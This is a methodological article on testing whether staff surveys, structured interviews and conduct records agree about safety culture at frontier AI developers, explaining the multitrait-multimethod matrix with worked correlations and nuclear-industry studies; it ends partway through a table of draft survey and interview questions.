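# Testing whether staff surveys, interviews and company conduct agree about safety culture at AI developers

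## What safety culture is and why agreement between methods matters

Safety culture is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety. The idea comes from nuclear power, where it took hold after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. People now apply it to frontier developers, the companies whose AI systems are among the most capable of their time. An outsider who wants to judge a developer's safety culture can survey the staff, interview them, or keep a record of what the company does. Any of these methods can mislead, so it matters whether their results agree. A standard tool for checking this is the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations proposed for psychological tests in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959).

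### Culture, climate and written policy

An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) originally defined safety culture in 1991 as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes nuclear plant safety an "overriding priority" and ensures that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002), a training guide for nuclear operators, reproduces this definition.

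The last phrase assumes that people know how significant an issue is. Nuclear engineers broadly agree on which failures are serious, but staff at AI developers do not. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's summary of that report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders think the problems can be fixed while others want training halted. Two employees with these opposing views could watch the same launch decision and disagree about whether the risk got the attention it deserved. A usable question for AI developers therefore has to concern something both of them can observe, such as whether leaders go ahead while the company's own safety checks are unfinished.

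The IAEA guide uses the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein's model, which divides culture into three levels, and gives an example of each. Artefacts are what a visitor can see and hear, such as a safety policy statement. Espoused values are what people say they support, such as "safety is the top priority". Basic assumptions are beliefs so familiar that nobody states them, such as the belief that targets require risk-taking. One company can easily have all three examples at once. The IAEA notes that many organisations call safety their top priority and then act otherwise.

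A written safety policy therefore shows only the surface of a culture, and so does a rating of that policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the documents in which developers set out how they will manage severe risks. xAI's document scored 75% for "speak-up culture" because it promises anonymous reporting and protection for whistleblowers. That score does not depend on whether xAI keeps the promise. The document scored 50% for "risk culture", with credit for mentioning employee surveys, although the passage is about asking staff to forecast AI capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors check not only that policies exist but also whether the organisation looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause incidents.

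Safety climate is employees' shared perceptions of safety priorities at a given time. Most staff surveys measure climate. The IAEA describes climate as more conscious and shorter-lived than culture, so a survey in the week after a public incident may record a mood that soon passes. The IAEA also says that climate often reflects whether present conditions match people's values. A developer that hires unusually cautious people could therefore get worse survey answers than a careless rival whose staff expect little.

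Watching behaviour does not solve the problem either. In *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions*, a study for the US nuclear regulator, Branch and Olson (2011) concluded that some of the most powerful parts of a culture are hard to see in what people do and that individuals do not describe them reliably. This is a reason to combine methods, but even a good combination may miss something.

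### The missing outcome

The usual way to test a measure is to compare it with the outcome it should predict, as a bank can do by comparing credit scores with later defaults. For a frontier AI developer, the outcome of most concern is a catastrophe, and catastrophes are so rare that the absence of one is little evidence of a good safety culture.

Invented figures can illustrate how little five years without a catastrophe reveal about how careful a developer is. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year and a careless one has a 2% chance. The chance of getting through five years without one is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%, for the careful developer and 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, for the careless one. An observer who began by thinking a company equally likely to be either kind should, after five clean years, put the chance that it is careful at 99.5 / (99.5 +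 90.4), or about 52%. If a catastrophe does happen, the evidence comes too late to be useful.

Smaller incidents are more frequent and provide some information, but the IAEA advises operators not to rely only on event statistics, which it calls too reactive. Incident counts from AI developers are also hard to interpret. A company that monitors its systems closely will find more incidents, and an open one will report more of them, so a low count can mean good control or poor detection.

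Agreement among independent measures is one of the few tests left. Campbell and Fiske borrow an example from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, in which a historian can be reasonably confident about a past event if the sources are numerous, independent and in agreement. Independence is essential because ten chronicles that copy one lost original count as one source, as do surveys, interviews and conduct scores that all go back to one news story.

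### One question, three methods

Take a single question: would leaders delay a launch over an unresolved risk?

- In a staff survey, employees rate a statement such as "Senior leaders here would postpone a launch if a serious risk remained unresolved", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The company's score is the average. It includes the expectations of people who have never been near a launch decision.
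- In a structured interview, the interviewer puts the same questions to everyone in the same order, and raters mark the answers on a scale that they wrote beforehand. The interviewer can ask for a case: when did someone last raise an unresolved risk shortly before a launch, who decided, and what happened next?
- For a conduct record, an assessor writes a scoring rule first and looks at the evidence afterwards. The rule might give one point if the company postponed a release in the past twelve months and gave a safety reason at the time, and a second point if it also published the conditions for going ahead.

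Press statements also bear on this question, though they don't belong to any of these methods. Daily Sabah reports that some employees fear executives will put profit before safety, that an Anthropic spokesperson said the company may hold back releases even when this is costly, and that an OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. The employees' fears resemble survey answers, but a reporter's sources are not a representative sample of the workforce. The spokespeople are stating espoused values. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports OpenAI's reply to David Robinson, a former safety employee who had criticised its culture. The company said that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down. This claim is more testable because an assessor can look for the dates when OpenAI did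 so.

The methods have different sources of error, but some overlap. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll by Movchan Agency in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. Fear of losing equity or its vesting was named by 40% as a reason for silence. The poll is weak evidence about frontier developers because "AI workers" is a far wider group and the question combined safety with accuracy. The motive is still worth taking seriously, since someone with unvested shares may soften their answers in both a survey and an interview. The two methods would then agree on a score that is too high. That fear would not bias a conduct record in the same way, but the record depends on what the company lets outsiders see.

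### Correlation, reliability and validity

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At +1 the scores lie on a rising straight line, at 0 there is no linear relation, and at −1 one score falls steadily as the other rises. For scores *x* and *y*, with averages x̄ and ȳ, the formula is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

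Here are invented scores for five developers on the launch question.

| Developer (invented) | Survey score | Interview score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1 |
| B | 2.5 | 3 |
| C | 3.0 | 2 |
| D | 3.5 | 5 |
| E | 4.0 | 4 |

The top of the formula is 4 and the bottom is √(2.5 × 10), or 5, so the correlation is 0.8. The two methods rank the companies similarly. If the interviewers had marked every company half a point lower, the correlation would still be 0.8, because it measures how the companies stand relative to one another. The correlation can therefore be high even if every developer on the list is unsafe.

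Reliability is the share of variation in a score that is consistent rather than random error, so a reliability of 0.8 means that four-fifths of the variation is consistent. Researchers can estimate it by repeating the survey after two weeks and correlating the two sets of results, or by splitting the questions into halves and correlating the scores on each half. Neither method shows that the survey measures safety culture, because frightened staff who give the same reassuring answers each time also produce a very reliable score.

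A score is valid if it reflects what it is meant to measure. Campbell and Fiske make both reliability and validity testable by defining them as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, using methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. They add that the independence of methods is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between the two. Repeating an identical survey is the pure case of reliability. Correlating two halves of a survey is slightly closer to validity, since the questions differ. Comparing a survey with an interview is closer still, but both depend on what employees are willing to tell. Comparing a survey with a conduct record is the closest of these to validity, so agreement there deserves more weight.

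The correlation between two methods' scores for the same trait is called the validity coefficient, and it can be low even when reliability is high. Campbell and Fiske reprint data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934 on the character of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of one another's courtesy had a reliability of 0.82 and correlated almost as highly, at 0.74, with their ratings of one another's honesty. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy, and that test correlated about equally, at 0.14, with the classmates' ratings of honesty.

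The correlation was low partly because the word-association test had a reliability of only 0.28 for courtesy. Random error lowers correlations, and in the standard theory of test scores the highest correlation one can expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Here that ceiling is √(0.82 × 0.28), or about 0.48. The observed correlation of 0.13 is far below it, so random error alone does not explain the low correlation. Anyone who had only the classmates' ratings would have seen consistent scores and no sign of a problem.

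Campbell and Fiske account for such results by treating every test as a "trait-method unit", whose score reflects both the trait and the procedure used to measure it. Separating the two requires more than one method and more than one trait. In a study of developers, the traits are facets of safety culture, such as whether leaders delay risky launches and whether staff can raise concerns. If survey and interview scores for launch delays correlate at 0.8, both methods may be measuring launch delays, or both may be measuring the company's generally good reputation. Comparing that correlation with those in the matrix that involve other facets helps to distinguish these explanations. Some overlap between facets will be genuine, though. Branch and Olson found that trust, accountability, respect and fairness go together in organisations, and that problems with one tend to accompany problems with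 the rest.

### No published matrix for AI developers

Searches of research papers, the web and the news up to late November 2026 found no published study that combines a staff survey, structured interviews and a conduct record for the same AI developers in one matrix. Developers may hold some of the data privately. Researchers use the matrix in neighbouring fields. For example, *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) applies it to ergonomic assessments of factory work.

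AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has developed the closest thing to a suitable staff survey. The anonymous questionnaire, created with Coventry University, is for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, who can also book an interview. It covers awareness of possible concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. AIWI plans to publish a report but states that it will not compare or rank companies, and respondents need not name their employer. These choices protect people who take a risk by answering, but they also mean that the results may not provide the company scores needed to calculate correlations with other methods.

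Published ratings score companies, but they draw on other material. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a "company survey", but it covers policies and practices rather than staff opinion. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of the eight companies answered the survey for an earlier edition. A first matrix for AI developers would need new answers from employees at several companies, collected so that the researchers know where each respondent works but the employer cannot find out who took part.

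## How to read a multitrait-multimethod matrix

Suppose that in a staff survey, AI developers that score high for delaying risky launches also tend to score high for letting staff raise concerns, with a correlation of 0.7. The two habits may go together, or employees who like their company may give favourable answers to every question. The survey alone isn't enough to tell which. The rest of the matrix gives correlations to compare with the 0.7, some between different methods measuring the same facet of safety culture and others between different methods measuring different facets.

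### Why two facets and two methods are the minimum

In Campbell and Fiske's trait-method unit, the method includes the wording, the answer scale and the person doing the rating. These features can affect scores for quite different traits, and the systematic variation they cause is called method variance.

An early example is the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences every separate rating of them. The psychologist E. L. Thorndike inferred it in 1920 from ratings of teachers, in which intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. He thought this unreasonably high, but he had only common sense to compare it with. If he had also measured voice quality by a different method, and found that it hardly correlated with rated intelligence, the 0.63 would probably have come from the raters.

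Using two methods to measure only one facet leaves a similar gap. Survey and interview scores for launch delays, for example, might both reflect a company's good reputation. The smallest useful design therefore has two facets and two methods. This gives six correlations: two for the same facet by different methods, two for different facets by the same method, and two for different facets by different methods. The last pair is the baseline for judging the others.

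### The layout

Campbell and Fiske made up a matrix of three traits (A, B and C) and three methods (1, 2 and 3) to show how the comparisons work. A1 is trait A measured by method 1. For AI developers, A could be delaying risky launches, B letting staff raise concerns and C learning from incidents, with method 1 as the conduct record, method 2 as the survey and method 3 as the interview. The numbers in the matrix are unrelated to AI.

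| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (0.89) | | | | | | | | |
| B1 | *0.51* | (0.89) | | | | | | | |
| C1 | *0.38* | *0.37* | (0.76) | | | | | | |
| A2 | **0.57** | 0.22 | 0.09 | (0.93) | | | | | |
| B2 | 0.22 | **0.57** | 0.10 | *0.68* | (0.94) | | | | |
| C2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.46** | *0.59* | *0.58* | (0.84) | | | |
| A3 | **0.56** | 0.22 | 0.11 | **0.67** | 0.42 | 0.33 | (0.94) | | |
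| B3 | 0.23 | **0.58** | 0.12 | 0.43 | **0.66** | 0.34 | *0.67* | (0.92) | |
| C3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.45** | 0.34 | 0.32 | **0.58** | *0.58* | *0.60* | (0.85) |

The upper half is empty because it would repeat the lower half. The rest has four regions:

- The nine figures in brackets are reliabilities. A measure would correlate perfectly with itself, so the diagonal holds its reliability instead.
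- The nine bold figures are validity coefficients, for the same trait by different methods.
- The nine figures in italics are correlations between different traits by the same method. The technical name is "heterotrait-monomethod".
- The eighteen plain figures are correlations between different traits by different methods, or "heterotrait-heteromethod". These measures have neither trait nor method in common, so their correlations should be the lowest.

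### Four rules and the reasons for them

The first rule is that validity coefficients should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to justify further work. If two measures of one trait do not agree at all, at least one of them has failed, or the trait is not a single thing. The coefficients here run from 0.45 to 0.67, so they pass, which is evidence of convergent validity. The remaining rules concern discriminant validity, which means that measures of different traits do not correlate so highly that they are indistinguishable.

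Under the second rule, a validity coefficient should be higher than the plain figures in its row and column within the same block, the square where two methods meet. The coefficient for A1 and A2 is 0.57, and the figures it must exceed are 0.22, 0.09, 0.22 and 0.11. All nine coefficients pass. Campbell and Fiske found that real tests often fail this rule. In a 1936 study of a social intelligence test, three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of a general mental test that used different kinds of task. There was therefore no evidence that the test measured a separate social ability. A survey scale for "letting staff raise concerns" would fail in the same way if it predicted a company's conduct on launches better than its conduct towards people who raise concerns.

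The third rule is that a measure should correlate more highly with measures of the same trait by other methods than with measures of other traits by the same method. If it doesn't, the method affects its correlations more than the trait does. A1 passes because it correlates at 0.57 and 0.56 with the other measures of A, but at only 0.51 and 0.38 with B1 and C1. A2 fails because it correlates at 0.68 with B2, but at no more than 0.67 with any other measure of A. Every measure by methods 2 and 3 fails at least one of these comparisons. Campbell and Fiske thought this failure was typical of research on differences between people.

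Finally, the traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods supply the scores. If launch delays are more closely related to raising concerns than to learning from incidents, that order should hold whichever method is used. A pattern that appears in only one method may be a product of that method. In the 1959 matrix, the correlation between traits A and B is the strongest of the three in every set, both within and between methods. Trochim's student guide, *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, uses the same numbers and describes this correlation as roughly twice as strong as the others throughout. That is true only in the sets that pair method 1 with another method. Within method 2, for example, the figures are 0.68, 0.59 and 0.58. However, the rule requires only that the order stay the same, not the ratios.

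Trochim begins by checking that the reliabilities are the highest figures in the matrix, as they should be, and Lancaster University's glossary entry *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* includes the same check. It is not one of the 1959 rules, but it is a quick way to spot a weak measure.

### What 0.57, 0.51 and 0.22 reveal

Three correlations involving A1 contain most of the argument. A1 correlates at 0.57 with A2, at 0.51 with B1 and at 0.22 with B2.

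The increase from 0.22 to 0.57 is the evidence of convergence, because both figures compare method 1 with method 2 and the correlation is much higher when the trait is the same. The increase from 0.22 to 0.51 is the evidence of method variance, because both figures relate trait A to trait B and the correlation is much higher when both scores come from one method. This second inference assumes that the measures are about equally reliable, as they are here, since an unreliable B2 would also lower the 0.22.

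A high validity coefficient can be misleading when the two methods are similar, because whatever they have in common tends to raise every correlation between them. Methods 2 and 3 have the highest validity coefficients in the matrix, averaging 0.64, against 0.53 for methods 1 and 2. But correlations between different traits are also higher across methods 2 and 3, averaging 0.36, against 0.14 across methods 1 and 2. Same-trait correlations therefore exceed different-trait correlations by just under 0.4 for methods 1 and 2, and by under 0.3 for methods 2 and 3. With the labels suggested above, the survey and the interview agree most, but the survey and the conduct record give better evidence about particular facets. Campbell and Fiske concluded that researchers can usually hope only for "relative validity", meaning agreement about a trait beyond what the methods have in common.

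Campbell and Fiske also considered discrimination harder to establish than convergence. Two clearly distinct methods that agree are enough to show convergence, but a matrix can separate a trait only from the other traits in it. A matrix containing only three facets of safety culture could not show whether the scores reflect employees' general liking for their company. Campbell and Fiske suggest including at least two traits that theory treats as independent. A study of developers could add something like satisfaction with pay. If launch-delay scores from one method correlated as highly with pay-satisfaction scores from another method as with that method's launch-delay scores, we would learn little about safety from them.

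### An interview and a checklist that mostly disagreed

Burwen and Campbell (1957) studied attitudes towards father, boss and peers, using an interview and a checklist of descriptive traits. Campbell and Fiske reprint part of the matrix from that study, based on 57 people. These are the correlations between the two methods, with the validity coefficients in bold.

| Checklist | Interview: father | Interview: boss | Interview: peer |
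|---|---|---|---|
| Father | **0.40** | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Boss | 0.19 | **−0.10** | −0.03 |
| Peer | 0.27 | 0.11 | **0.23** |

Attitude towards father passes the second rule, since 0.40 is higher than every other figure in its row and column. Attitude towards boss has no validity. The result for peers is marginal, because interview answers about fathers predicted checklist answers about peers slightly better (0.27) than interview answers about peers did (0.23). With only 57 people, that difference means little, since a 95% confidence interval around 0.23 runs from about −0.03 to 0.46.

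Within the interview, attitudes towards father, boss and peers correlated at 0.64 to 0.76. The 0.64 between father and boss does not show that people have a general attitude towards authority, because attitudes towards peers, who are not authority figures, correlated just as highly with the other two. Across methods, the correlation between father and boss fell to 0.19 or 0.08, depending on which method measured which attitude. If an interview study of AI developers found high correlations between all its facets, that would be no better evidence of a strong overall safety culture than the 0.64 is of a general attitude towards authority.

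The checklist was also unreliable. Its reliabilities were 0.24 for father, 0.34 for boss and 0.55 for peers, and the extract gives none for the interview. Even with a perfectly reliable interview, the expected correlation for father would be at most √0.24, or about 0.49. The observed 0.40 is close to that limit, so the two methods may agree about fathers better than the raw figure suggests. For boss, the limit is about 0.58, and random error does not account for the observed −0.10. An unreliable checklist also lowers all the correlations between methods, so the method variance in the interview may be smaller than it looks.

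### When leaders rate themselves

Campbell's studies of military leadership, published in 1953 and 1956, compared officers' ratings of their own leadership behaviour with ratings by their subordinates. Only one of the 11 variables, Recognition Behavior, had a validity coefficient (0.29) higher than the correlations between different variables across the two groups of raters. No variable passed the stricter comparison with correlations between different variables within the same group of raters.

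Even the one success may have been luck. With 11 variables, each validity coefficient is compared with 20 others in its row and column. If it tended to be no higher than the others, it would still be the highest about once in 21 times. Treating the 11 comparisons as independent, the chance of at least one such success is roughly 40%. A study that interviewed executives at AI developers and surveyed their staff could have the same problem, and a single facet that passed would not be enough to validate its measures.

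Leaders and subordinates sometimes agree more than this. *Multitrait Multimethod Matrix* (Kenny, 2012) reprints data that Mount published in 1984, in which managers, their supervisors and their subordinates rated the managers on administration, feedback and consideration. For consideration, the correlations between the three pairs of raters were 0.35, 0.49 and 0.40. Each was higher than any correlation between consideration and a different trait across the same two groups of raters. For feedback, supervisors' and subordinates' ratings correlated at only 0.07. Subordinates' ratings of feedback correlated more strongly with supervisors' ratings of consideration, at 0.28. This suggests that these raters could judge consideration but gave little usable evidence about feedback, a difference that an average over all three traits would have hidden. Kenny also estimates that method variance was greatest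 in the subordinates' ratings, which is a reason for caution about staff surveys that ask employees to judge their leaders.

High agreement can also arise because one group of raters has seen the others' ratings. In one assessment, 124 first-year clinical psychology students rated themselves on 22 traits, and teammates who had lived with them for six days rated them on the same traits. The assessment staff then rated the students after seeing both sets of ratings. The coefficients that Campbell and Fiske list average 0.43 between staff and teammates, but only 0.21 between teammates and the students themselves.

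The teammates' ratings may have influenced the staff's. But the staff had also seen the self-ratings, and their average correlation with those was only 0.25, so influence is unlikely to fully explain why staff and teammates agreed. They may also have agreed because both were rating someone else and both sets of ratings combined the views of three people. An assessor who reads survey results before scoring a company's conduct creates the same uncertainty about why the two agree, and could avoid it by scoring the conduct first.

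### Correcting for error and testing the rules

Most of these judgements rest on comparing numbers by eye. Trochim likens the skill to a doctor reading an X-ray and accepts that researchers may legitimately reach different conclusions. Kenny lists the lack of a standard for "good" results as a limitation.

In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the original rules but change how researchers apply them. They begin by correcting the correlations for measurement error, which requires several questions, preferably three or more, for each combination of trait and method. A statistical model called confirmatory factor analysis separates what the answers to these questions have in common from the error in each one, and the matrix then contains correlations between the common parts. This correction would help with a measure as unreliable as Burwen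 and Campbell's checklist, but it does not remove method variance. If employees give flattering answers to all four survey questions about launch delays, the flattery is part of what those answers have in common.

The next change is to test each rule formally. For the second rule, Marsh and colleagues subtract the average correlation between different traits measured by different methods from the average validity coefficient, and calculate a standard error for the difference. For the fourth, they correlate the pattern of relations among traits in one method with the pattern in another. Campbell and Fiske had already done this for the clinical psychology students, and found a correlation of 0.84 between the patterns in self-ratings and teammates' ratings.

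Marsh and colleagues also suggest that the method may be worth studying in itself. Their example used data on 18,047 eighth-grade students in Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States, from a 2007 international study of mathematics and science. The traits were self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject), intrinsic motivation, extrinsic motivation, aspirations and achievement. Five school subjects took the place of methods, so the example shows how the statistics work but does not compare different ways of measuring, such as a survey and a conduct record.

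Self-concept in mathematics correlated at 0.51 with self-concept in physics, but at only 0.20 with extrinsic motivation in physics. Over the whole matrix, correlations for the same trait in different subjects averaged 0.43. They exceeded correlations for different traits in different subjects by 0.28, which is a clear pass. They exceeded correlations for different traits in the same subject, the third rule's comparison, by only 0.04.

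That small advantage depends on the achievement scores. In the published matrix, achievement in one subject correlates with achievement in another at 0.68 to 0.82. Without achievement, each of the other four traits correlates with itself across subjects at an average of about 0.35, and with the others within a subject at about 0.55. These four traits fail the third rule by a wide margin, even though the overall average passes the formal test. Researchers who adopt these tests should therefore also report the result for each facet.

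Treating school subjects as methods would also have hidden the finding that motivation and achievement correlated more strongly in mathematics (0.28 on average) than in any other subject (0.16 at most). Campbell and Fiske had observed in 1959 that a response habit one tester wants to remove may be a trait another wants to measure. Similarly, if a developer's employees criticise it in an anonymous survey but praise it in interviews, they may be afraid to criticise it openly. A researcher would need other evidence to conclude this, because the survey and interview questions may have differed.

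Marsh and colleagues advise using more than 200 cases. A study could survey that many employees, but a conduct record produces one set of scores per company, and there are far fewer than 200 frontier developers. A matrix that compares companies will have to rely on the simpler comparisons Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959, and every correlation will have wide uncertainty.

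## Choosing the facets and building the staff survey and interview

There are few frontier developers to compare, so a study needs a small number of facets that are as distinct as possible. Nuclear researchers faced a similar choice in the early 1990s, and their work is the closest precedent for combining a staff survey, an interview and observed conduct.

### The nuclear precedent

Jacobs and Haber (1994), in *Organizational processes and nuclear power plant safety*, reviewed earlier studies of nuclear plants and other industries that depend on very high reliability. From these they drew up a list of 20 organisational dimensions related to safety. They defined each one and developed four ways to assess it:

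- an employee survey, in which staff answer questions themselves
- a structured interview, with questions on the 20 dimensions
- a behavioural checklist, on which observers answer yes or no to statements about the plant and its operations
- behaviourally anchored rating scales, which tie each score to a described behaviour. Employers had used such scales to assess individuals, and Jacobs and Haber extended them to a whole plant.

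They piloted the methods in two nuclear plants to test whether they were workable. They found the results encouraging, both for spotting potential safety issues and for supplementing probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how likely different accidents are. The abstract gives no correlations between methods, and a correlation across two plants would be uninformative anyway. A straight line passes through any two points, so the correlation is always +1 or −1 unless the plants tie on one of the methods. Researchers could instead compare the 20 scores that each method gives a single plant, but that would show whether the methods agree about the plant's relative strengths, not whether they agree about which plant has the better culture.

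The design is also too large for a study of AI developers. Its 20 dimensions and four methods make 80 measures with 3,160 correlations among them, whereas three facets and three methods make nine measures with 36 correlations.

Haber and Shurberg's later study, *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Versus Non-Nuclear Organization*, analysed 7,283 survey responses from nine US Department of Energy facilities, four of them nuclear. Nuclear staff gave higher average scores for the importance of safety, trust in supervisors, the accuracy of information, coordination and commitment. Staff at the other sites scored higher on passive and defensive habits, such as avoiding blame. Haber and Shurberg did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, and they had no convergence figures to publish because they used only a survey.

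Job satisfaction was also slightly higher at the nuclear sites. Those sites may have been better places to work as well as more attentive to safety, or contented employees may have answered every question favourably. Contentment alone would not explain why nuclear staff rated their work as more hazardous. A second method would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

Badia, Navajas and Losilla (2020) used two of the four methods in *Safety Culture in the Spanish Nuclear Power Plants*. They analysed surveys from 4,326 workers at all of Spain's operating plants, along with anchored rating scales completed by a representative sample of workers. In both, workers judged their own organisation, so agreement between the two sets of scores would be closer to reliability than to validity in Campbell and Fiske's terms. An interview differs more from a survey if someone outside the company applies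 the rating scale.

Schöbel, Klostermann and colleagues (2017), in *Digging deeper!*, used interviews in an assessment they developed at one German nuclear plant and repeated at another. At the first plant, 24 middle managers rated how far staff followed 64 safety-related work practices. All staff then received a questionnaire asking them to rate, from 1 to 7, how far the plant followed each relevant practice and how far it ideally should. The researchers counted a practice as a gap if at least 40% of respondents rated the ideal two or more points above the reality. They found eight gaps, which they explored in 15 interviews and two day-long workshops. At the second plant, they lowered the threshold to 35% and found three gaps, all among the first plant's eight.

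Unlike the questionnaire, the interviews and workshops showed that staff at both plants saw a gap in planning for the loss of expertise, though for different reasons. One plant gave new employees extra tasks instead of easing them into their predecessors' jobs, and the other had trouble hiring outside experts.

However, these interviews could not confirm the questionnaire, because the interviewees had taken part in earlier steps and were asked to explain gaps already found with the questionnaire. Schöbel and colleagues published no correlations between methods. They describe the approach as having adequate validity, but their evidence is largely participants' opinions of it, which show that the people who used the approach accepted it, not that its methods converge. For example, managers at the first plant rated the practices 6.25 out of 7 for their relation to safety culture.

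### Three facets of safety culture

None of these studies provides a ready-made set of facets for AI developers. The three facets below are narrow enough to define and produce evidence that every method can detect.

| Facet | High level | Low level |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders put safety before schedule | When a serious risk is unresolved near a deadline, leaders move the date or restrict the release, even at a commercial cost. | Leaders keep the date and shorten, skip or overrule safety checks. |
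| Staff can raise concerns without reprisal | People who raise concerns keep their pay, role and standing. | People who raise concerns lose work, influence or their jobs, and colleagues learn to keep quiet. |
| The organisation learns from incidents | After an incident or near miss, the company finds the causes, changes how it works and checks that the change helped. | The company repairs the immediate fault or blames someone, and similar incidents recur. |

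Employees can rate all three facets in a survey and describe cases in an interview. Outsiders can sometimes see a postponed launch, a dispute with a former employee or a change made after an incident. We will score these events by fixed rules in the conduct record.

A developer can also do well on one facet and badly on another. It might postpone a launch under pressure from a regulator and then sideline the employee who found the problem. Another developer might welcome criticism from its staff and still launch on the planned day.

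Some correlation between facets is still real, because fear of blame leaves an organisation with fewer incidents to learn from. At Schöbel and colleagues' first plant, 41% of respondents saw a gap for the practice "Employees are not blamed for reporting errors", and interviewees expected this to reduce reporting. Workshop participants traced the problem to daily morning meetings, where top managers discussed unreported errors and blamed individuals and departments for them. The definitions in the table limit the overlap by using one facet for what happens to the person who speaks up and another for what happens to working practices after an incident.

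Existing guides draw the boundaries between facets differently. EFCOG's *A Guide to Safety Culture Evaluation* (2015), which a group of US Department of Energy contractors wrote for its members, puts an environment "free from retribution" under leadership and error reporting under organisational learning. Two studies could therefore both report a score for "learning" but measure different things.

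A question about whether managers act on concerns would fall between raising concerns and learning from incidents, so it is better to leave it out of both scores. A British survey shows why such questions need particular care. In *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)*, Siegl, Clarke and colleagues surveyed 3,480 workers at 15 nuclear organisations and put feeling safe to report and confidence that someone will act on the report under the same heading. On a scale from 1 to 5, workers averaged 3.81 for feeling safe but only 3.44 for confidence.

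The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act, also gives examples of a healthy risk culture. Most of the examples in the July 2025 version are about raising concerns. In these examples, staff can challenge decisions about risk and say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable speaking up, and the company reminds them of its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against workers who inform the authorities. The code covers safety before schedule only indirectly, through examples of leaders who set the tone and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. None of the examples directly covers learning from incidents, though one is that the company acts on internal reports.

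The anonymous surveys and the absence of retaliation are useful in a matrix because they offer two ways to measure the same facet, raising concerns. A researcher could give each developer a survey score and a conduct score for this facet, then correlate the two across developers.

### Whether employees can tell the facets apart

A Spanish study gives reason to doubt that survey answers will separate the facets. *Safety Culture Assessment in High Reliability Organizations* (López de Castro, 2017) includes a test, which he and his colleagues first published in 2013, of the IAEA's model of safety culture. The model groups 37 specific attributes into five dimensions. The researchers had 290 students, and then 48 experts in organisational behaviour, help check whether the attributes fitted the dimensions. They also surveyed 468 workers at a Spanish nuclear plant. Several attributes did not seem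 to belong to their assigned dimensions, and a model with a single dimension fitted the data better than the IAEA's five.

Siegl and colleagues concluded the opposite about their own questionnaire, in which they found six distinct dimensions. They began with six, moved to seven after a first survey of 952 workers, and settled on a different six after the second survey. At each stage they merged or revised parts of the questionnaire because questions meant for one dimension were also related to others. The dimensions may be distinct, but some are closely related. In the first survey, correlations between dimensions ran from 0.33 to 0.85, while those within dimensions ran from 0.49 to 0.90.

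A little arithmetic shows what this means for a matrix. Suppose that survey and interview scores for the same facet correlate at 0.60, an invented figure. If both methods measure every facet equally well and their errors are unrelated, the expected correlation between different facets across the two methods is

0.60 × (true correlation between the facets)

If the true correlation between the facets is 0.33, the result is 0.20, well below the validity coefficient of 0.60. If the true correlation is 0.85, the result is 0.51, a gap of only 0.09. With ten developers, the standard error of a single correlation of 0.60 is about 0.2, so a gap of 0.09 would be too small to detect. If the facets are really one thing, as the Spanish result suggests, there is no gap. The survey and interview could still agree about which developers have a better safety culture overall, but the matrix could not support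 separate claims about launch delays, raising concerns and learning.

The Spanish result may not carry over to a comparison of companies. All 468 workers were at the same plant, so their answers differed because of their jobs, experiences and moods. A cheerful worker may rate everything highly and a tired one may rate everything poorly, which makes the dimensions look like one. Averaging over many employees removes much of this individual variation, so the averages for ten developers could show differences between facets that individual answers had hidden. The facets could also be even harder to separate in company averages, for instance because employees at a successful company think well of everything it does.

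Researchers should decide before collecting data what they will do if the data do not show the facets to be distinct. The simplest plan is to combine the facets into one score and report only whether the methods agree on it. If they instead search afterwards for a pair of facets that happens to look distinct, another study is unlikely to repeat the result.

### Writing the questions and rating scales

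The following wording is a starting point that nobody has yet tested at an AI developer. Employees rate each survey item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) or choose "don't know".

| Facet | Survey item | Interview question |
|---|---|---|
| Safety before schedule | "Senior leaders here wait for planned safety checks to finish, even when this delays a launch." | "Tell me about the last time a safety check threatened to delay a launch. Who decided what to do, and what happened?" |
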